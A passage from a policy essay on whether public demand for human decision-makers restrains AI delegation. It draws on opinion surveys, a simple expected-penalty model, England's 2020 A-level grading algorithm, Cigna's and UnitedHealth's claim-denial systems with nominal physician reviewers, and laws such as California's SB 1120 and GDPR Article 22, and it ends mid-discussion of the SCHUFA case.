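# Consequential AI decisions that the public does not see

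## Why people want a human to decide, and when that wish constrains anyone

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort job applications, price insurance, approve loans, trade securities, order stock and write software. A person still looks at every case in some of these uses, but others involve delegation, where an AI system makes or carries out the decision without a human judging that case. Most people dislike delegation when the decision is important and concerns a person. They want a human to make the decision, or at least answer for it, and many want this whether or not the human decides better than the machine. One name for this wish is legitimacy demand.

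Legitimacy demand can slow the spread of AI. A hospital or ministry that expects public pressure over an automated decision may keep its staff in charge even where a machine would cost less. Public pressure here means the penalties that voters, customers, protesters, journalists or litigants impose on an organisation for how it decides. If such pressure worked everywhere, it would keep people in charge of important decisions without any new law.

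The claim examined here is that legitimacy demand, the public's wish for a human to decide, restrains AI in decisions that consumers and citizens meet directly, and hardly anywhere else. A rejected mortgage applicant can complain, but hardly anyone outside a trading firm, a warehouse or an AI laboratory sees what software decides there. The laboratories matter most for the control of advanced AI because developers use their own AI systems inside the company, including for research on new systems, a practice called internal deployment. An ordinary voter cannot tell which choices in that research a person made.

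### Where the wish comes from

Some people think AI decides badly, which may partly explain why they want a human to decide. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that their view that AI does worse than people at recommending whom to hire had barely changed. Such doubts should fade if AI proves itself, but a British experiment suggests that part of the wish for a human to decide would remain.

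Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave UK participants short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare claims and bail assessments, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each person read a randomly chosen version. One version described human officials doing the work, and another described an AI system and its benefits. The remaining versions repeated the AI description and each added a paragraph on one drawback.

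The purely favourable description raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also strengthened people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Wuttke and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party hands a task to another that it cannot fully watch. Citizens may be unable to assess how the AI system reaches its decisions. The state may come to depend on the system and lose the staff who could take the work back. A citizen who thinks a decision is wrong may have no effective way to contest it. When the text mentioned any one of these problems, readers' sense of lost control was about 5.4, compared with 4.14 among readers of the human version, and roughly two thirds wanted the state to use less AI.

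That larger effect is not very surprising, since these readers had just read a paragraph of bad news. The smaller shift under the favourable description is more informative, because that text gave readers no reason to complain. Greater accuracy would not remove this shift either, because someone who loses a benefit wants an official who can hear the details of their case, change the outcome, and who may suffer for getting it wrong.

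In every version with AI, though, the researchers told participants that AI was doing the work. Outside an experiment, someone has to find out that AI is being used.

### What the surveys asked, and what they left out

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the largest recent survey, which questioned 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It covered five decisions: whom an employer hires, who gets a loan, whom a college admits, which prisoners leave on parole and which patients go first for a medical procedure. For each of these, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved. Respondents were more willing to let AI help without having the last word, which 34% would allow for hiring and 26% for parole.

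The respondents came from an online panel that does not draw people at random, though the researchers set quotas and reweighted the answers to match the population. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the sampling method is unlikely to change the overall finding of "fewer than one in ten". A New Jersey survey by Rutgers researchers found nearly the same result a year earlier. For the same five decisions, between 7% and 9% of respondents would leave the final decision to AI (ROI-NJ, *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J*, 2025).

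People still want a human to decide even as they become more familiar with AI. In the national survey, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of the whole sample. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." Party loyalty does not explain this preference either. Between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats and Republicans swapped places on whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

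Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults whether people should have a legal right to deal with a human. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reported that about 73% wanted legal restrictions of this sort in government, 74% in education and essential services, 76% in legal proceedings, and 79% in medical and mental health care. The share was also 79% for cases where an AI "decides against you". These figures are much higher than the share in the Rutgers survey who would keep AI out altogether. The difference makes sense, because a right to reach a person is a milder request than a ban on AI, and the question did not mention drawbacks such as longer queues or higher fees.

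*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two Swiss surveys from an earlier period of AI, one before ChatGPT launched and one after. In early 2022, 1,514 people answered the questions, and 1,488 others answered the same ones in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose who should make each of seven decisions, with options ranging from AI alone, through AI with a human checking and a human with AI advice, to a human alone.

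Averaged over the seven decisions, the share choosing a human alone rose from 18% to 26%, and the share calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Only 7% chose AI alone in 2023, and about two thirds wanted some combination of person and machine. Answers varied greatly with the kind of decision. Only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight for ending a patient's therapy, while people were far more accepting of software that spots fake news on a social network. The two groups answered 17 months apart, so the study cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change. But the results are evidence against the idea that people grow content with automated decisions as AI becomes part of ordinary life.

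| Survey | Who answered | Decisions or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, 2026 | 5,154 US adults | Hiring; loans; college admission; parole; priority for a medical procedure |
| Johns Hopkins poll in The Independent, 2026 | 2,122 US adults | Government; education and essential services; legal proceedings; medical and mental health care; any case where an AI decides against someone |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | 1,514 and 1,488 Swiss adults | Fake news detection; liability insurance premiums; loans; medical diagnosis; selection for a job interview; ending therapy; releasing prisoners |

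Nearly every decision in the table affects an identifiable person, who receives a refusal, a diagnosis or a bill. The table has no decisions about financial market trades, suppliers, stock levels, prices between companies or military targets, and none made inside an AI company about what to train, how to test it or when to deploy it. There are polls on related subjects. The University of Maryland found that 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and voters in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety standards for the most powerful AI to every alternative. But those questions concern rules for a technology, not who should make a given decision.

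The gap in the Swiss survey was partly deliberate. Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of AI systems in use today and their obvious further developments, and to disregard machines that surpass human intelligence. That was sensible for a study of loans and diagnoses, but it means the answers cannot show how the public would feel about AI running AI research. People might object strongly if asked, or they might regard it as a technical matter for the company.

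### When accuracy and price count for more

Survey questions about principle let people favor a human decision-maker without giving anything up. In several experiments that required a trade-off, people cared less about whether a human decided.

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from December 2019, long before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of imaginary systems for processing permits and asked which they preferred. The systems differed at random in several features, including accuracy (80%, 90% or 99% of decisions correct), the cost of each application, whether applicants could get information about the algorithm, and how much of the decision an official made (from none to 75%). Because the features varied independently in this design, called a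 conjoint experiment, the choices show how much each one affected people's preferences.

People preferred the systems with the most human involvement for work visas, and for parking permits where officials had little discretion. The effect was small compared with those of cost and accuracy. Where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred only 25% human involvement, which looks more like distrust of the official than of the algorithm. Adding people did little to make up for a system's faults, but a right of appeal did raise acceptance. This fits the part of the demand for legitimacy that is about having someone answer for a decision rather than having someone make it.

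Medicine gives a more recent case with higher stakes. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults in December 2024 to imagine seeking help for a rash. Each person chose between two visits six times. In every visit, an AI system made the initial diagnosis from a photograph. A clinician's presence raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI system that did worse than a general practitioner, one that outperformed specialists raised it by 32.5 points. One that matched a general practitioner raised it by 19.1 points, about as much as a clinician's presence. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration raised it by 11.1 points.

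Both experiments are limited as evidence against legitimacy demand because every option included AI, so respondents who wanted none could not say so. The survey in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a commentary from the Biden years, does not have this limit. The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch let about 4,000 people choose between a human and an algorithm, and 52.2% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% did. The stakes were modest: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, and a traffic fine of several hundred dollars, for which 56% chose the human.

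Half the respondents in one study chose an algorithm, while fewer than a tenth in another would let AI have the final say. Parole is a more serious matter than a gift card, and choosing for oneself is different from setting a rule for everybody, but information probably matters as much. Bambauer and Risch told most of their respondents how often each decider made mistakes, and when they withheld this, 65% chose the human. Someone who has just learned that software turned down their loan application seldom knows its error rate. The Rutgers answers are therefore a better guide to people's first reaction, and the experiments are a better guide to how they might respond if the organisation could show that its system is cheaper and more often right.

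The restraint may then weaken even in hospitals and benefits offices as AI improves. It can also weaken if the human stays but does less. In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the patient study, warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI at each patient's visit. A clinician who lacks these is a nominal human reviewer, a person who formally approves AI decisions without the time, information or power to change them. Patients cannot easily tell whether the doctor in the room is overseeing the AI or only approving its decisions.

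### From a wish to a cost

Suppose that the wish is sincere and widespread. An organisation still has no reason to act on it until several things have happened:

1. The decision affects someone.
2. That person, or a journalist or campaigner, learns of the decision.
3. They know that AI made it.
4. They object to the use of AI, and not only to the outcome.
5. They can impose a cost, for instance by suing, voting, going elsewhere or making a scandal.

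A decision's audience is the people who learn of it, know that AI made it, and can reward or punish the decider. Many decisions have no audience, often because people don't know that AI made them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of respondents said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, which suggests that people can't already tell. The same respondents judged 12 statements about AI and got 48% of them right on average, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise an automated decision unaided.

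A simple condition puts the steps together. Public pressure prevents delegation when

$$p_{\text{seen}} \times p_{\text{blamed}} \times L > S$$

Here $p_{\text{seen}}$ is the chance that people outside the organisation learn of the decision, and $p_{\text{blamed}}$ is the chance that, if they learn of it, they blame the use of AI. $L$ is the penalty they would then impose, and $S$ is what the organisation saves by delegating. All four are the organisation's own estimates over the same period, so a board may delegate because it wrongly expects the decision to stay hidden, or hold back because it overestimates the public's anger.

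Two invented cases show how much depends on the left-hand side. The numbers are purely illustrative.

A university considers letting AI decide which applicants to admit, which would save £2 million a year. A backlash from applicants, parents and newspapers would cost the university £10 million in legal costs, withdrawn applications and a hurried return to the old system. Because thousands of people receive the decisions, the chance that people notice the AI's role is 0.9, and the chance that they then blame the AI is 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.6 × £10 million, or £5.4 million. That is more than the saving, so the university keeps its admissions staff.

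A wholesaler considers letting AI choose its suppliers. The saving is again £2 million and the penalty again £10 million, but a supplier that loses a contract hears only that another firm made a better offer. The chance that anyone outside learns how the wholesaler chose is 0.05, and the chance that they then blame the AI is 0.3. The expected penalty is £150,000, so the wholesaler lets AI choose. The public would have to threaten a penalty of more than £133 million to prevent this by raising the penalty alone.

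Because the terms are multiplied, one very small term keeps the expected penalty low even when the others are large. Better surveys, angrier voters and heavier fines would change little for the wholesaler as long as nobody sees the decision. If disclosure raised the chance of being seen to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the expected penalty would be £2.7 million, enough to change the wholesaler's choice.

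The university can also reduce its expected penalty by adding nominal human reviewers. Suppose it pays £300,000 a year for a few members of staff to sign off several hundred of the AI's choices an hour, and that this lowers the chance of blame from 0.6 to 0.1. The expected penalty falls to £900,000 and the saving to £1.7 million, so the university now delegates. Public pressure has changed what applicants see, but the AI still makes the decisions.

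Even over many years, the risk of exposure constrains hidden decisions less than one might hope. Exposure is the moment when a hidden decision becomes publicly known, through a leak, a lawsuit, an accident or a disclosure. If the wholesaler runs a 5% risk of exposure every year, the chance of at least one exposure in ten years is about 40%. The expected penalty over the decade is then around £1.2 million, against £20 million saved. Accidents also expose the systems that failed, so a system that works well, or whose failures nobody traces back to it, can keep making decisions indefinitely without a public argument about whether it should.

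The condition is crude because it assumes that managers weigh averages, whereas a cautious board may refuse even a small chance of ruin. It also leaves out every other reason to keep a human, such as a legal duty, professional pride or doubt about the software. The saving, $S$, is also rarely fixed. A firm whose rivals have already delegated stands to lose business by holding out, which raises $S$ and makes a given amount of public anger less effective.

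### Attention, and who else might be watching

The penalty in the condition depends on how many people care, a question political scientists studied before they studied AI. The political economist Pepper Culpepper developed the idea of "quiet politics" by studying the rules on company takeovers, which matter greatly to managers but which few voters follow. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) summarizes the finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." *Quiet politics* (2011), which discusses the book, defines salience as the importance of an issue to the average voter relative to other issues. When salience is low, business can usually get the rules it wants by lobbying and lending officials its expertise.

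The public's wishes constrain decision-makers through attention, which is limited. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are watching, and that this can happen on only a few issues at a time. Groups with little money can still win if they draw media coverage. But reporters and editors choose the stories they think people want to hear about, which may not be the most important ones. For example, a pupil with an unfair grade makes a better story than a change in how a company tests its software.

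Culpepper writes about how business shapes rules, which is different from how an organisation decides to use AI, but the argument carries over because inattention lowers the penalty in both cases. It also shows something the wholesaler example leaves out, that quiet politics does not require secrecy. A company may describe its use of AI in a public filing and face no penalty because nobody outside the trade reads the filing.

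Exposure does not guarantee an outcry either. In a later book with Taeku Lee, Culpepper asks why some corporate scandals lead to reform and others don't. According to California Review of Books' *Billionaire Backlash*, their answer is a combination of anger, clear information that someone is being harmed, and an opinion the public already half holds. The surveys show that such an opinion exists about loans, parole and medical care. There is little evidence either way about decisions on suppliers, trades and the running of an AI laboratory, where the victim is also harder to identify.

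Decision-makers can answer to audiences other than voters and newspaper readers. In a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament or the press, but also a court, an audit office or a professional body.

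This account is more demanding than the five steps because it requires an explanation as well as a punishment. A crowd outside a ministry can punish without learning how the system worked. A nominal human reviewer doesn't meet the requirement either, because people can question the reviewer but the reviewer can't explain the decision.

Bovens's account also covers decisions that the public never sees. A specialist overseer, meaning a regulator, auditor, trading partner, insurer or outside evaluator with access to such decisions, can question a firm and impose consequences on it without voters knowing. It is less clear whether such an overseer can substitute for legitimacy demand. An insurer wants to know how often the system fails and what the failures cost. If failures are rare and inexpensive, it has no particular reason to ask whether a human made the decision.

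## Exam grading in England and insurance denials in the United States

In August 2020 a statistical model set A-level grades in England, and the government withdrew them four days later. In the same period, software at two of the largest American health insurers influenced refusals to pay for blood tests and nursing care, and very few patients knew. Both cases concern identifiable people and resemble the decisions in the surveys, so comparing them helps test whether public pressure depends on people seeing the decision. All of this software is much simpler than today's AI, and one insurer's system did little more than compare codes with a list, but people still make the familiar complaint that nobody looked at their case.

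### England's A-level grades

Pupils in England take A-level exams at about 18, and universities offer most places on condition of particular grades. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the exams regulator replaced them. In each subject, teachers proposed the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils. The regulator's model then predicted how many of each grade the school would have earned, using the school's past results adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams. Exam boards gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

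Suppose the model predicted only one A*, the top grade, for a class of 30 at a school that had rarely done better. The pupil the teacher ranked second would get an A at best, even if the teacher had proposed an A* for the top two pupils and both would have earned it. The lower grade would come from the results of older pupils at the same school.

Ofqual had reasons not to use the teachers' grades directly. Research suggested that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict results, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had based their grades on how pupils would perform on a good day. Teachers' proposed grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools also graded more generously than others, so a pupil's grade would have depended partly on the school. When Ofqual tested its own method on 2019 data, the method placed more than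 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But a pupil could lose a university place because of a one-grade error.

The model lowered about two in five of the grades teachers had proposed, though only 3.6% of final grades differed from the proposal by more than one grade. Overall results were better than the year before, with the share of grades at A and above up by 2.4 percentage points. This did little to comfort pupils, who compared their grades with what their teachers had expected. Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in classes with fewer than about 15 pupils, because no model can reliably predict results for such small groups.

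The method also looked unfair to poorer pupils. Carr, a reporter at the newspaper Schools Week, wrote that the model had lowered their grades more than those of better-off pupils. Ofqual replied in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall. It had cut proposed grades more for better-off pupils at the top of the grade scale and more for poorer pupils lower down.

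Pupils had sat no exams and knew that the regulator, Ofqual, would adjust their teachers' grades. But Schools Week reported that Ofqual withheld the full details until results day, 13 August, so that nobody could work out a grade early. After the results came out, pupils protested in the streets, including outside the education ministry in London, and on 17 August the government decided to award the teachers' grades.

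Under the settlement, each pupil received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). If people had wanted a human to decide on principle, the calculated grades that were higher than the teachers' should have been withdrawn too, but hardly anyone protests against a grade that is too generous. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for legitimacy demand than it first appears. It better shows what a large group can do when all its members see a loss on the same morning.

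### PxDx and the doctors who signed

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency in the autumn of 2021. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter signed by one of its doctors that the test was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden found the wording vague and suspected a careless review, but he knew nothing about the system behind the denial.

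In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to describe PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that the insurer Cigna uses to review claims. Software checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a company doctor, who signs refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

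Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. If they had spent five minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full time for the two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February.

Cigna saved money because the refusals were fast. An ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. The bills on the PxDx list were for about that much, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay them. In 2014 its planners estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is less than a proper review would have cost. Cigna added the test, although the planners had noted that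 patients would have "a negative customer experience". In general, the company expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told the reporters that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. In court it called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped build the system, defended it more frankly, saying that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, that reviewing them would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for care that patients don't need.

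Some of that defence is reasonable. An insurer has to refuse some claims, and a list at least treats the same codes the same way. A human who reads the file does not always do better. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without the test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that Cigna should pay.

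But a patient could not tell a considered refusal from an automatic one. Each person received one letter with a doctor's name on it, about a sum that many would reluctantly pay. The 1.2-second review time appeared only in Cigna's own records, which former employees and leaked documents made public. By then PxDx had been running for more than a decade.

After PxDx was exposed, Cigna faced a congressional inquiry and a lawsuit. A letter from Congress, which ProPublica also reported, noted that about 80% of Cigna's denials of another kind were overturned on appeal, and warned that PxDx might be making customers pay for care their insurance covered. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the lawsuit proceed. The judge found that all six patients had not adequately stated claims for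 denied benefits, but allowed them to try again. By late August 2026 only two of the six remained as named plaintiffs, and both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### nH Predict and the promise of a physician

PxDx mostly concerned bills of a few hundred dollars. The dispute at UnitedHealth is about whether old and injured people can stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a new patient with records of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

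Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, aged 91. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that the family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. The family says the algorithm made the decision to stop coverage. Reporters at the medical news site STAT exposed the program in 2023, almost four years after naviHealth began using it for UnitedHealth's members. They obtained internal documents in which naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

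UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. If the process works this way in practice, a physician, not the program, has made every refusal. The 1% target gives reason to doubt this, because coordinators choose which cases reach a physician, and a coordinator who could be disciplined for long stays has a motive to send on every patient who passes the predicted date.

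The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. Social media posts have presented this as a 90% error rate for the algorithm, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to everyone else. Appeals also succeed often at other insurers. Across all insurers, more than 80% of appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals succeeded in 2023. Better evidence comes from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The program arrived together with the new contractor and its management, so the finding doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the program.

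Federal Medicare law overrode several of the families' claims under state law, leaving a claim for breach of contract. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims, so the question is whether the company kept that promise. The families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid, because they would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that a program would replace the promised review.

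The claim against UnitedHealth puts a monetary value on having a human decide, which the surveys could not do. But it is a fragile basis for restraining AI because it depends on what UnitedHealth promised. An insurer that rewrote its policies to mention software might defeat the next lawsuit without changing how it handles any case.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on staff incentives, expected savings and its internal AI review board, some going back to 2017. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's source code or data. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* (ArentFox Schiff) points out that the public won't see the documents either, so for now only the court and the families' lawyers can read them. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set December 2027 as the date by which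 the case must be ready for trial. In September the same judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and told the parties to propose later deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Any trial will therefore come more than eight years after the program entered use.

### How far visibility explains the difference

England's pupils won in four days, but the American patients could not object as a group until reporters exposed the software. This is good evidence that hidden decisions escape public pressure. Weeks of nursing care matter to a family at least as much as an exam grade, yet nH Predict ran for years without a public argument. We can therefore infer little about the pressure a decision will face from whether it affects consumers, unless we also know what those consumers can see.

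Visibility explains less of what happened next. The public has been able to read about PxDx and nH Predict since 2023, but more than three years later no court has decided whether either insurer acted unlawfully. England differed in other ways that probably mattered as much. Pupils all received their results on the same day, while insurance denials go out one at a time to people who don't know one another. A minister who needed votes could reverse the grades with an announcement. Replacement grades were ready because teachers had already submitted one for every pupil. The main drawback was grade inflation, which affected universities and pupils in other years rather than the government's budget. To reverse course, Cigna would have had to hire dozens of doctors or start paying the bills again.

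In the case of Medicare, the government announced the use of AI in advance. Traditional Medicare seldom requires doctors to ask permission before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation. Since January 2026, a trial named WISeR has required it for more than a dozen procedures, including some spinal injections, in six states. Private companies review the requests, and the agency that runs Medicare invited them to use AI. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a company earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, a human clinician must review every refusal, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

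The trial is visible and unpopular, and it affects patients directly. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described it with words like "horrendous". In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Yet the trial is still running, under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. A House committee voted in June to cut off the trial's funding, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the trial.

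US officials say that prior authorisation reduces fraud and waste, an argument that the protesters in England did not face. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) is sharply critical of the trial but acknowledges the reasoning that paying doctors for each service gives them an incentive to order too many. Taxpayers may want the resulting savings. Some of the anger is also about delay and paperwork, which a slow human office could cause too.

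Announcing the trial did not make its individual decisions public, either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue for the records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of them in September. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reported 5,944 refusals and one wait of 83 days, figures that the public learned only through the lawsuit. A patient knows how long their own request has taken but can't tell how common such a delay is.

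Medicare's officials had access and noticed the problems early. Between January and March, they wrote to four of the six companies, in letters that became public only in October. They told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit for an initial decision was three. They questioned the Washington company's pattern of refusals and threatened to withhold the Ohio company's pay. The agency did its job as a specialist overseer without any help from public opinion, but it also designed a payment that rewards refusals. The deduction for lost appeals does little to offset that reward if patients appeal as rarely as Cigna expected.

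### What a law can demand of the reviewer

Cigna's doctors reviewed refusals in name only. They were signing them long before the scandal, so anger about AI did not create their role. Many states already required a company doctor to review any refusal on medical grounds. Those laws reflect the same wish for human review as the surveys, and Cigna met them by having doctors sign the refusals.

The older laws seemed to forbid the way Cigna used PxDx. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland required doctors to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who merely approved the software's output would find it difficult to comply. Some Cigna executives also wondered whether the plan was legal, but a former official said that the company's lawyers had approved it. PxDx still lasted for more than a decade,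 mainly because nobody outside Cigna knew how long its doctors spent on a claim.

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may make that judgement, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. Read literally, the law prohibits clinicians from signing 50 refusals in ten seconds, because they must open and consider each patient's medical history.

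Other states differ in how much human review they require. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement. Nebraska only prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a refusal, a rule that a company could try to satisfy with a quick human approval. State laws also leave large gaps. Federal law shields Medicare Advantage plans from most state rules, as the families suing UnitedHealth discovered, and it does the same for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

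Even the strict laws set no minimum time for a review, so a rushed review can become nominal. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Debby Day, a doctor who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, opened the files and found that nurses had entered the wrong name, body part or disease. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain refusal. Day says that managers, who tracked how long each decision took, responded by telling her to work faster and threatening her job. A doctor who gave in to that pressure would still be licensed and have the file on screen, and might appear to comply with SB 1120.

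Public pressure can lead to careful human judgement, as it did in England, where pupils received grades from teachers who had taught them and thought about each one. Those judgements already existed, so using them cost the government little. An insurer has to pay doctors for the time they spend reviewing claims, and every extra minute reduces the savings that made the software attractive. It will therefore tend to pay for as little review as the law and its regulator accept.

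Regulators could find out how little human review these decisions receive. Each month Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and anyone who saw 121,000 refusals beside one doctor's name would have known that the doctor was not reading them. For slower systems, regulators could also ask how often doctors overrule the software and whether they are penalised for it. SB 1120 allows inspection of the software, but inspectors could learn more about the human review from the scorecards.

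## Laws that guarantee a human decision, and the decisions they leave out

California's SB 1120 covers one kind of decision in one industry. The European Union and Colorado have written broader laws on automated decisions that cover loans, jobs, schooling and public benefits. Legislators could use such laws to put a human in charge of choices that nobody outside an organisation sees, since they don't have to wait until a decision becomes visible. But the laws they have passed mostly protect the same people the surveys asked about.

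### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

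Only people can use this right, because the GDPR protects information about people, not companies. The article also excludes decisions in which a person plays a real part, since they are not "solely" automated.

Software may still make important decisions about people alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists human intervention among the possible safeguards. A bank can therefore let software turn down applicants as long as a member of staff will reconsider the cases of those who object. If bank customers objected as rarely as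 Cigna expected its patients to appeal, a human would review about one refusal in twenty.

Lawyers usually justify Article 22 of the GDPR by appealing to human dignity. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, describes the article's purpose as stopping people from becoming the mere object of a machine decision. This is close to a demand for legitimacy, because the argument applies however well the machine decides.

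### SCHUFA and the word "solely"

A lender could try to escape Article 22 by buying a credit score from another firm and having an employee enter the refusal. The lender would argue that a human had made the decision, and the scoring firm would argue that it had made no decision. The EU's highest court considered a dispute of this kind after a lender received unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about a person the court calls OQ and refused OQ a loan. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

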